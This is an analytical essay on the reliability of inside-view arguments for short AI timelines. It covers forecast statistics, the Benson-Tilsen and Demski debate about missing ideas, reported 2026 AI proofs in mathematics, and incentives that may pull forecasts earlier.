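# How reliable are inside-view arguments for short AI timelines?

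## What is an inside-view argument for short timelines?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Strictly, it is a probability distribution over dates, but people usually quote a single number from it, most often the median. The two most common milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and transformative AI, which is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

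Forecasts of these milestones differ widely. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Early in 2025, Amodei expected AI equivalent to a country of geniuses possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Amodei, but not Erdil, has confident short timelines, meaning that he thinks AGI or transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive within about ten years.

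People who are confident in short timelines mostly argue from an inside view. They base their forecasts on a causal account of AI progress, which covers how much computing power goes into AI, how training methods improve, and what the newest systems can do. An outside-view forecast is instead based on how often similar events have happened or how long they took.

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the think tank RAND, lists eight targets that forecasters mean by the term. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap exists because automating all labour takes deployment as well as ability,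 and part comes from how the survey framed the question. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between the dates when a capability first exists, when firms use it widely, and when society measurably changes. When American factories electrified, the productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

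The threshold for AGI is not sharp either. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is obvious from the valley but hard to locate once hikers are in the mist. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best existing systems already count as AGI. Ord would set the threshold higher but agrees that the question is debatable.

### Median, modal year and serious possibility

The median of a timeline forecast is the date by which a milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The modal year is the single year in which it is most likely to arrive. Calling an early date a serious possibility means only that the probability of arrival by then is too large to ignore, perhaps 10% or 20%.

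Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and probably the best-known advocate of short timelines, has published a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the version that Ord discusses, the most likely single year (the mode) is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that the milestone arrives by then. The median is 2030, and the central 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. The mode comes before the median because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed by decades, which skews the distribution toward later dates.

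So "2028 is the most likely year", "it will probably have happened by the end of 2030" and "it could happen next year" are all fair reports of Kokotajlo's view, and none of them implies that he is confident about any particular year. His view still counts as confident short timelines. Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after, which adds up to about a three in four chance by January 2037. Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but a median of 2038, so it does not quite count as confident short timelines.

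Confusing these numbers has led to misreporting. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superhuman systems follow. That year was the team's mode, and their medians were later. It had been Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, as co-author Eli Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but his median had moved later by publication. Scott Alexander, another co-author, told readers of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to treat the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". Several newspapers nonetheless reported a confident prediction for 2027. When the team published new medians, the same newspapers compared them with the old mode and announced a much longer delay than had occurred. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since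 AI 2027*, a post from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reports that between April 2025 and January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

### The curriculum team

The standard illustration of the inside and outside views comes from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. The LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces the passage. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team designing an Israeli high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After the team had made good progress for about a year, he asked everyone to write down how many months it would take to get a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months.

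Kahneman then asked a member who was an expert in curriculum development about other teams that had tried to build a curriculum from scratch, and how long they had needed from a comparable stage. The expert answered that about 40% of those teams had given up. The rest had all taken seven to ten years, as far as the expert could recall. Kahneman asked whether this team was better than the others, and the expert judged its resources and potential slightly below average.

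No one disputed the figures or acted on them. The team carried on and took about eight more years to finish, which was within the range the expert had recalled and more than three times the longest estimate on the slips of paper.

The expert had just taken part in the same exercise as everyone else, but brought up the statistics only when asked directly. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that an inside view anchors a prediction on plans and scenarios. People picture the steps that lead to the end and add up the time for each. The total leaves out delays such as an illness, a quarrel or a change of minister, because nobody can say in advance which of them will happen. A reader of Ord's essay made much the same point about *AI 2027*, noting that a project might take four months when written out step by step, but six once the planner allows for delays. A scenario with no unexpected delays will tend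 to reach its milestones earlier than its writers' own median forecasts.

The parallel with AI is imperfect, though. Kahneman's colleagues were predicting their own work, where optimism is an obvious danger, and they had a set of near-identical projects to compare it with. AI forecasters have no such set, and they dispute which past cases count and even what "outside view" means. Inside-view forecasts also don't always give early dates. In a review of forecasts with figures from 2022, Epoch AI classed researcher Ajeya Cotra's model as an inside view. The model compares the computation needed to train a human-like mind with what developers will be able to afford, and its median was 2052. A leading outside-view model, which treats the history of AI research as a run of failed attempts and uses it to estimate when one will succeed, had a median beyond 2100. Epoch AI attributed the difference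 mainly to the outside-view models' long tails, which probably correspond to futures where AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. The inside-view models extrapolate inputs that people already understand.

### The argument in steps

Versions of the inside-view case for short timelines differ in detail, but most of them share a skeleton.

1. AI systems have become steadily more capable as developers have used more computing power and better training methods. This is an observation.
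2. The trend will continue for at least several more years. This is an extrapolation.
3. AI will soon do much of the work of AI research. This is an extrapolation too, with some observations behind its starting point.
4. Progress will then speed up, and AGI or transformative AI will follow soon after. This is almost entirely a projection from models.

The observed rise in capability is the least contested part of the argument. Abram Demski, a researcher who puts roughly even odds on runaway self-improving AI by 2029, compares the models to students in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He says GPT-1 wrote at about the level of an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-3 at high-school level in 2020, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. Capability has kept rising since then. Benjamin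 Todd notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026.

Predicting future progress from that record requires a further premise. Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would not be a coincidence, because the systems learn mostly from text that humans wrote. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as stated and offered a causal one instead. Developers had already got past the limits of imitation twice, first by training models on human judgments of their answers and then by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, and they could plausibly do so again. The revised argument is better because it supplies a mechanism, but it still depends on future inventions.

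Someone who accepts that the trend will continue still has to decide which trend to extrapolate. Todd argued in March 2025 that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of answering, and software that lets models act as agents. They have kept working so far. But progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so many of the resulting forecasts assumed a pace between the old and new ones. The faster pace lasted, and those forecasts were too slow. Progress could also slow down. Sarma and colleagues mention technical plateaus, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as possible causes.

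For the claim that AI will take over AI research, the most explicit calculation comes from the AI Futures Project in its August 2026 update. The milestone there is an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers today. The simple version of the model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every d months, so that after t months

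u(t) = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d).

Kokotajlo's median guesses are a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling time of 5 months for the excess over 1. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in the spring of 2028. Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's earlier models relied mainly on the time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

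Today's speed-up is the observed part of this calculation, but nobody has measured it well. A controlled study by the evaluation group METR found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a factor of about 4. If the true figure were 1.2 and everything else stayed the same, the wait would be 33 months instead of 21. Staff surveys deserve some suspicion. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and concluded that the report's survey of model use was weak evidence, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

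The last step rests on a feedback loop: AI that speeds up research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Work by the researcher Tom Davidson, summarised by Sarma and colleagues, suggests that even partial automation could shorten the path to full automation to a few years. METR likewise criticised Anthropic's report for overlooking the possibility that research accelerates substantially before AI automates all of it. The AI Futures Project judges that AI has begun to speed up research by an amount worth modelling, but most of the expected speed-up is still to come. In its August update, the group lowered its estimate of the chance of very fast acceleration, because developers have to train a new model before a software improvement takes effect. It also made explicit that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in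 to slow it, so a reader who expects such intervention would put the dates later.

If someone assigns 80% probability to each of the three extrapolations, given that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Being confident in short timelines on the basis of this argument therefore requires high confidence in every step. However, the product is a lower bound on the probability of short timelines, because ordinary progress could reach AGI without dramatic acceleration.

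### Causes and support

Critics of confident short timelines often conflate two complaints. The first is that people hold the belief because their friends and colleagues do, or through deference, which means adopting a person's forecast because of who holds it, without checking the reasons. The second is that the evidence does not support the conclusion, because the argument has a gap, the model is fragile, or its users have a poor track record.

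There is good evidence that social causes influence timeline forecasts, much of it from the forecasters themselves. In the debate with Benson-Tilsen, Demski admitted to having a median of decades after talking with some colleagues and single-digit years after talking with others. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. In the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, Lifland attributes the change at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

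None of this shows that the belief is false. When AGI arrives depends on chips, algorithms, money and politics, and Demski's choice of company changes none of them. But a person's opinion is not useful evidence if it has a bad cause. Suppose a reader starts at 30% for AGI within ten years and then learns that a colleague is confident of it. If the colleague was twice as likely to become confident in a world where AGI really is near, the reader should move to about 46%. If the colleague merely repeats what everyone in the office thinks, and would have done so whether or not AGI was near, the reader should stay at 30% rather than drop to, say, 10%.

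Lifland has also made the opposite error. In 2021 Lifland's median for transformative AI was around 2060, partly because of a rule of thumb that people in AI safety are selected for short timelines. The rule may well have been true, but it was no substitute for examining their arguments. By July 2022 AI had done far better on two standard tests than Lifland or the forecasting crowd expected, and Lifland's median had moved to 2050. Deference can also favour later dates. The surveys behind Kokotajlo's estimate of the coding speed-up implied a doubling time of about three and a half months, but Kokotajlo used five, partly out of deference to two researchers who thought the growth was slower.

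Benson-Tilsen objects that people who expect AGI soon move from "AI performs many new tasks" to "AI will soon perform truly novel ones" without stating the premise that connects the two. If that is right, the argument doesn't support its conclusion, even if its supporters arrived at it independently. This would not show that timelines are long, because any estimate of the date would then have to rest on other evidence. Benson-Tilsen's stated aim is only to show that AGI within ten years is not extremely likely.

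## Is there a missing step between today's AI and general intelligence?

In their written debate in July 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski disagreed less about the technology than their forecasts suggest. Both expected AI to keep improving, and Demski agreed that the models available then did badly on novel problems. But Demski put the chance of runaway self-improving AI by 2029 at about 50%, while Benson-Tilsen put the chance of AGI by 2030 at a few per cent at most. Benson-Tilsen wanted to know what justified Demski's confidence.

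### The unstated premise

Benson-Tilsen thinks the usual case for short timelines leaves out a premise when it infers from AI's success at many new tasks that AI will also succeed at truly novel ones. AI can succeed at more and more tasks of familiar kinds for a long time without succeeding at an unfamiliar kind.

He suggests several premises that could fill the gap. Perhaps AI has been mastering increasingly novel tasks and will continue to. Perhaps AI doesn't need to be creative, because it can speed up human researchers enough for them to invent creative AI within a couple of years. Or perhaps current systems are already fully creative. Demski defended the first two. Each premise is a substantial claim that needs its own evidence. Benson-Tilsen had mostly failed to get confident people to say which one they relied on.

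Benson-Tilsen counts an idea as novel, or "originary", if the person who has it worked it out instead of copying it. For example, a small child mostly works out what a chair is and then learns to attach the word, so the child originated the idea even though it is old. He says language models mainly copy such concepts from what people have written. When a commenter pointed out how few humans ever advance the frontier of a science, Benson-Tilsen answered that almost every child has the ability he is talking about.

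Benson-Tilsen also defines AGI more demandingly than most. His *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) describes it as AI that changes the world the way humanity did, by figuring out how to figure things out and then building powerful things with the results. He adds that AI could be transformative without being AGI in this sense. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at human level or above, and an AI might well meet that definition without meeting Benson-Tilsen's. So when he gives AGI a low probability, he isn't forecasting a decade in which AI changes little. In the comments under the debate, he said that working self-driving cars, or AI that replaced people in some customer-relations jobs, wouldn't surprise him very much.

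### Five steps to a spread-out forecast

Benson-Tilsen set out his own view as an argument in five steps.

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A given piece of silicon doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. So, before anyone looks at the evidence, general intelligence is probably a long way off.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas.
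4. People should therefore hold a fairly uninformed view, shifted somewhat toward earlier dates.
5. An uninformed view spreads its probability over many years, which makes for a long timeline.

Demski accepted that some ideas are missing, though he expects them to be easier to find. He also accepted that steel doesn't assemble itself into bridges, but noted that bridges become much more likely once people are trying to build them. He rejected the inference that general intelligence is far off, because the same reasoning would put bridges far off too. A commenter replied that bridges *were* far off at most times when there weren't any. That is true, but it doesn't help with dates. The argument applies equally well ten years before the first bridge and ten thousand years before it, so it depends almost entirely on the third step.

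Benson-Tilsen also uses the bridge analogy to answer two intuitions he often hears. One is that nothing stands in the way of AGI any more. He replies that bridges don't hold weight merely because nothing prevents them, and that somebody has to understand loads. Daniel Kokotajlo counters that things that grow do tend to succeed unless something blocks them, and that animal breeders get results without understanding how their animals work inside. Benson-Tilsen answers that breeders choose among genomes that evolution has already refined, and that AI researchers have no such stock to choose from.

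The other intuition is that AGI needs just one more ingredient, such as memory or self-play (learning by playing against copies of oneself). He objects that a working example of an ingredient may be a weak version of it. AlphaZero mastered board games through self-play, but a child's play has far more structure than a game against a copy of oneself.

Benson-Tilsen listed three weaknesses of the models of 2025 as evidence for the third step. The models did badly on truly novel tasks, they needed far more data than people do, and a person with the same knowledge could have done much more with it. Demski agreed that the models had all three, and that these weaknesses would point to longer timelines if they lasted, but he didn't expect them to last.

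### The missing update

The obvious evidence against the third step is that people can now talk to a computer much as they would to a person. Benson-Tilsen thinks most people rightly conclude from this that researchers have built something surprisingly general, but fail to conclude that holding a conversation takes less general intelligence than they had thought. He calls this second conclusion the missing update.

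Suppose, for example, that someone gives a 10% chance that general intelligence is near, and believes that computers would be nine times as likely to converse fluently in that case as they would be otherwise. When a computer does converse fluently, the person's estimate rises to 50%. But then the system fails at things that any fluent human can do, which shows that fluency was weaker evidence than it seemed. If fluency was only twice as likely when general intelligence is near, the estimate should have risen only to 18%.

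*Views on when AGI comes* gives a reason to expect this kind of mistake. When a person talks correctly about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, listeners can assume that the person also understands the objects intuitively, and can recognise them in a new setting or see what happens when one property changes. Benson-Tilsen argues that this assumption fails for language models because developers optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and common in the data. Signs of deeper understanding tend to take longer to show and to be harder to score.

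Demski accepted much of this. In 2016 he privately gave even odds that deep learning could lead to AGI, with language-based systems coming first, and he was still surprised when it began to happen. He had expected that level of fluency to come with more understanding. He sees two possible explanations. The rest of the understanding may require different methods, which would mean long timelines. Or it may simply be late, in which case today's models are like the first aeroplanes, which were real but poor.

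As a rule about evidence the missing update is sound, but it has no natural stopping point. Someone could apply it to every new achievement and conclude each time that the achievement had needed less intelligence than people thought. To avoid that, a sceptic has to say beforehand what would count. Pressed by a commenter, Benson-Tilsen named three things, and in the debate he predicted that language models probably wouldn't do them in the next few years:

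- come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of human mathematicians;
- do insightful science on their own;
- match the language models of the time after training on 300 times less data.

He later thought that the last figure should perhaps have been 1,000 or 3,000.

### Demski's replies

Demski thinks AI companies can supply missing ideas mainly because they have already got past the limits of imitation twice. Training on human ratings raised the limit from what people write in large quantities to what people can recognise as good. Training on computer-graded problems raised it again, to anything a test can measure, which can include performance far above the human level.

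Beyond that, Demski imagines systems moving toward the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining things people already know. The phrase came from someone at the live debate. No real system could reach all of it, because the closure includes a proof of every provable theorem, and he conceded to a commenter that he should have limited the amount of computation. Even a small part of the closure would still be more than any human expert knows.

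Two pieces of research persuaded Demski that the weaknesses of current models weren't permanent. In a study by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function could sometimes write out its code. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained models on roughly as much language as a person encounters and matched GPT-2, a 2019 model. Neither result impressed Benson-Tilsen. He said the first shows a model attaching a label to a concept it already has, which is the less important half of what the child does with the chair. He discounted the second because GPT-2 was much worse than current models. Demski answered that the challenge ran on small budgets, and that his earlier view of language models would have ruled out even GPT-2's level on so little data. That is a fair reason for him to have changed his mind, but most of what needs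 explaining is the improvement from GPT-2 to modern systems.

Mateusz Bagiński, who attended the live debate, compared it to a game of whack-a-mole. Each time Benson-Tilsen named a shortcoming, Demski named a fix, but Bagiński argued that Demski should expect further shortcomings that nobody had named yet. The comparison comes from arguments about AI safety, where an optimist may have an answer to every known danger but none to the unknown ones. Demski replied that the two cases differ because the first uncaught failure of a superintelligent system could kill everyone, whereas capabilities researchers whose new model disappoints can try again without limit. They also need to fix only the shortcomings that stand in the way of automating AI research.

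Bagiński replied with a stronger version of the argument, that the shortcomings may have a common source that nobody reaches by fixing them one at a time. Bagiński added that unlimited retries show only that researchers will succeed eventually, while the disputed claim was a 60% chance by 2030. This second point is logically right, because a five-year forecast needs an estimate of how many tries it will take and how long each will last. Demski answered that AI helps researchers fix the shortcomings, so they get faster as they go.

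That answer assumes that AI can speed up research without being very creative. Demski thinks a lack of implementation has held AI research back more than a lack of ideas. A professor may have a vision of a thinking machine that takes thirty years and several generations of graduate students to build. If AI cut the thirty years to a few weeks, researchers could try all the neglected ideas in the literature, combine the good ones and learn from the results. Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI would speed up research, but doubted that it would more than double the pace of the work that leads to AGI. He thinks the missing ideas are of a kind that most people never have and a great thinker has several times in a life, and that giving people ten times as much spare time won't produce ten times as many. He also thinks the leading companies are working on something else.

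Demski asked why the ideas had to be so rare. A competent programmer can often make an ordinary algorithm ten or a hundred times faster by working through it, and AI researchers, like programmers, can quickly test whether a change helps. He saw no good reason to treat the field's recent progress as irrelevant. Benson-Tilsen replied that someone who saw the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight might predict a horse-drawn carriage that can pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that much more powerful, but people had to invent several other technologies first.

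Demski also suspected that "creativity" was coming to mean whatever AI hadn't done yet. No agreed line separates a real innovation from a clever use of existing knowledge, and most innovations look obvious afterwards. If "knowledge" meant only what people have written down, a calculator would be creative whenever it multiplied two numbers that nobody had multiplied before. Demski asked whether a benchmark could capture what Benson-Tilsen had in mind. Benson-Tilsen thought not, because benchmarks consist of short, similar tasks with clear scores, which are what current training is best at. He may well be right, but then his three predictions are the main way to check his view.

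### How long a wait do missing ideas imply?

Demski began the debate with a probability of about 50% by 2029, and Benson-Tilsen also quoted him at 60% by 2030. He put the chance of superhuman AI at no more than 10% if nothing changed before July 2030 except that training runs became 568 times larger. The rest of his probability depended on inventions that nobody had made yet. When he went through the next few years step by step, he noticed that major changes in training had come only about once every two years. That left time for one or two more before AI would have to take over much of the innovation itself. Otherwise, scaling would have to be enough on its own before the money for it ran out, around 2028. He wasn't sure that either was plausible, and lowered his estimate to about 30%.

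Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the companies' current kind of work leads to AGI by 2030 at less than 4%. In the comments, he put the overall chance of AGI by that date at 0.5% to 1%. In a 2023 essay, he gave 3% to 10% for the following 10 to 15 years, with a median of about 2075. He said he would find little to discuss with someone who gave 10% by 2030, but that he and someone who gave 25% ought to be able to find a specific disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

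A simple model shows how two people can agree that ideas are missing and still end up this far apart. *Views on when AGI comes* suggests starting from Erlang distributions, which describe the wait for a fixed number of random events. If k ideas are missing, and they arrive at an average rate of r a year, the probability that all of them have arrived after t years is

P = 1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

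Nobody knows k. The last two columns below therefore treat every number of missing ideas from one to ten as equally likely.

| Average rate of new ideas | Three missing, within 10 years | One to ten missing, within 5 years | One to ten missing, within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a decade | 8% | 5% | 10% |
| Two a decade | 32% | 10% | 20% |
| Five a decade | 88% | 25% | 50% |

Demski's rate of one major change every two years is five a decade, which gives a five-year figure of 25%, close to the 30% he ended with. One a decade is closer to Benson-Tilsen's picture and gives 5%. The match with Demski's figure deserves limited weight, because real ideas differ in size and depend on one another, and allowing for up to twenty missing ideas would halve the numbers in the last two columns. But the model does show that a lack of ideas isn't enough to make a timeline long. It widens the forecast,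 and the median depends on how many ideas are missing and how quickly they come. The forecast also depends on which ideas count. Demski counts the two recent changes in training as the sort of idea that leads to AGI, and Benson-Tilsen mostly doesn't.

The rate need not stay constant either. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that AGI is unusually likely in this period because computing power for AI is growing about four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history, so developers are quickly passing through the amounts that AGI might require. Benson-Tilsen replies that this argument holds only if every necessary input is growing, and that the supply of original thinkers about intelligence is growing much more slowly. His reply was reasonable in 2023, but it is weaker if AI can come up with some of the new ideas.

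### The mathematics of 2026

In 2025 Demski reported that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it would usually produce a plausible proof with a basic error, often a step that assumed the conclusion. Newer models made the same errors, but they were harder to spot. Late in 2026, AI settled three famous open problems in under two weeks. All three solutions come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

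The Riemann hypothesis, which is more than 160 years old, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its model Claude to attempt it. Anthropic reported that Claude failed but improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof found with Claude. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code proves it, and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

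Alpöge contributed a lot to the proof. It is based on an older argument by Stepanov that settles a similar question in a different setting. That argument relies on a notion of multiplicity with no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Alpöge says he had a new idea that worked in a simplified case and steered the work toward the right analogy. Claude then took over much of the technical development, in an area that Alpöge says he knows little about. At one decisive point, it proposed how many copies of a known construction to chain together to imitate the missing multiplicity.

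People did less in the other two cases. Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is about what a computer can calculate efficiently using only addition and multiplication. Its standard example compares the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. Both multiply one entry from each row and column, in every possible combination, and add up the products, but the determinant gives some products a minus sign. For the table containing the numbers 1 to 9, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450 (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*). Computers find determinants of large tables quickly, but Valiant conjectured that no similarly quick method exists for the permanent if a computer may only add and multiply. The new proofs show that he was right. The harder question of whether P equals NP remains open, because ordinary computers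 can also manipulate individual bits (Naru News, 2026, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?*).

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean code, while staff helped with the presentation. OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points.

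On 2 December Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. An internal Claude model showed that the answer is no by building an operator with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, rebuilt the Lean proof, and three separate checkers accepted it. Mathematicians already knew of such operators on the broader class of Banach spaces, so the result extends a known phenomenon to a case they had been unable to settle for decades.

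These results seem to be new, although some earlier AI solutions were not. Of 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Terence Tao had tracked, 14 turned out to be in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). But it is hard to believe that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had gone unnoticed in a journal. On VP ≠ VNP, Zhang quotes Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, as saying that the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

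### What the proofs refute, and what they leave standing

They refute the view that language-model systems can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written. They also show that the basic errors Demski described in 2025 weren't permanent. So the first candidate premise, that AI is succeeding at more and more novel tasks, is much better supported than it was during the debate.

One of Benson-Tilsen's arguments looks weaker as a result. Demski had compared rising capabilities to water rising behind a dam. Benson-Tilsen replied that the recent rise came from a second dam upstream, the stock of human text, which was now fully open and could add no more water. He accepted that there might be other dams. Demski expected one of them to burst soon, and he was right at least about mathematics.

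The proofs are weaker evidence against Benson-Tilsen's broader position. They don't tell us about sample efficiency, since the models were trained on far more text than a person reads. They also don't show that a model can learn over years, as a person does. During the debate, a commenter, Noosphere89, argued that this was the central weakness of current systems, because their weights stay fixed after training and they have no lasting memory that would let them build on small insights. Benson-Tilsen didn't accept that this was the missing piece either, and saw it as another claim that AGI needs just one more ingredient.

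It is harder to judge whether the models formed new concepts. People had posed all three problems decades earlier and supplied much of the mathematics that the solutions use. But a proof can contain a new concept even if the question is old, and the chained construction in the Riemann proof is a candidate. Mathematicians will have to read the proof to find out. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't yet prove them in readable form. Alpöge expects much shorter versions of the proof to follow.

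At least five months after the debate, a commenter asked Benson-Tilsen whether AI solutions to two Erdős problems had changed his mind. He replied that they had changed it very little, because proving something new is a much broader category than inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts from models' reasoning and using them in further theory. Even then, he added, it might turn out that finding such concepts doesn't require much general intelligence.

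He can also explain the results in other ways. He expects AI to do impressive things on highly "algebraic" problems, by which he roughly means problems that a solver can grind through without forming new concepts, and he admits that he can't always tell in advance which problems those are. He also said in 2025 that an AI performance could have up to two of three properties: interesting, superhuman and general. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is plainly interesting and superhuman, so it fits his view as long as it isn't also general. These claims are consistent, and he made most of them before the proofs appeared. But because his view so easily allows for an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it doesn't predict much about what AI will do next.

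One commenter on the 2023 essay proposed a cleaner test, which is to train a system on no human mathematics, give it only the basic axioms of set theory, and see whether it can solve more than 95% of the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Benson-Tilsen agreed that success would be astonishing and would probably meet his test about concepts. The 2026 proofs don't bear on this test, because they draw on a large library of human mathematics.

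Cole Wyeth, another sceptic, thought the missing step was the ability to carry out plans. He considered this the strongest objection and thought Benson-Tilsen had overlooked it. In 2025 Claude ran a small vending-machine business worse than a high-school student would have. Wyeth said that competence at this kind of task would raise his probability of short timelines to at least 75%, and that a time horizon of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind. Writing 73,000 lines of Lean would take a skilled person far longer than 16 hours, although a formal proof is a better-defined task than the projects Wyeth meant. Benson-Tilsen never put much weight on this test, noting that chess programs were already superhuman at finding paths to a goal last century.

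The proofs matter to forecasting mainly because they bear on how fast new ideas arrive. Benson-Tilsen estimated that rate from the history of human thought, in which the deepest ideas are very rare. Human researchers failed to prove VP ≠ VNP for 47 years, and then two companies' models proved it on the same day. Human history is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will produce difficult ideas, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer. AI research is partly such a field, because a company can train a model and measure whether it has improved. But each attempt costs far more than running a proof checker, and a company could easily discard an idea too early if its benefits appear only after years of learning.

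## Do money, secrecy and selection push forecasts earlier?

Few people can judge how quickly AI will come up with new ideas in AI research. Most must rely on people who work in the field, many of whom work for organisations that gain money or influence when others expect AGI soon. In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, former AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor argued that social and political pressures were distorting forecasts, mostly toward early dates. She mentioned that 73% of technology executives said they expected AGI within ten years, and thought people were "being duped into believing a lie".

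### Taylor's argument

Taylor first argues that funders tend to reward optimists, because anyone who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project looks more valuable if AI can succeed soon. Her example is the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that a simulated human brain was ten years away. The European Union put €1.3 billion into the project, but it had not produced a simulated brain by 2019.

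Fear of a rival can have the same effect. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build AI on computers with many processors working in parallel. In response, American companies formed a research consortium and the Defense Department started a large programme. Ten years later the Japanese project was petering out, and some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to get more government research money. Taylor heard a similar argument in conversations about AI risk: other people will soon build AGI carelessly, so we have to build it first. This argument gives the people who make it a reason to ask for more resources, whether or not the forecast behind it is any good.

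Taylor also thinks the field treats its critics badly. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT, argued that the AI programs of the day left out basic forms of human thought. He recalled that colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Her modern example is Gary Marcus, who had been pointing out the limits of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, since 2012. Some researchers answered that he offered no solutions. Taylor objects that a critic can be right without having one. If the field listens only to critics who have their own plan for building AI, every criticism it hears comes with a new reason to expect AI soon.

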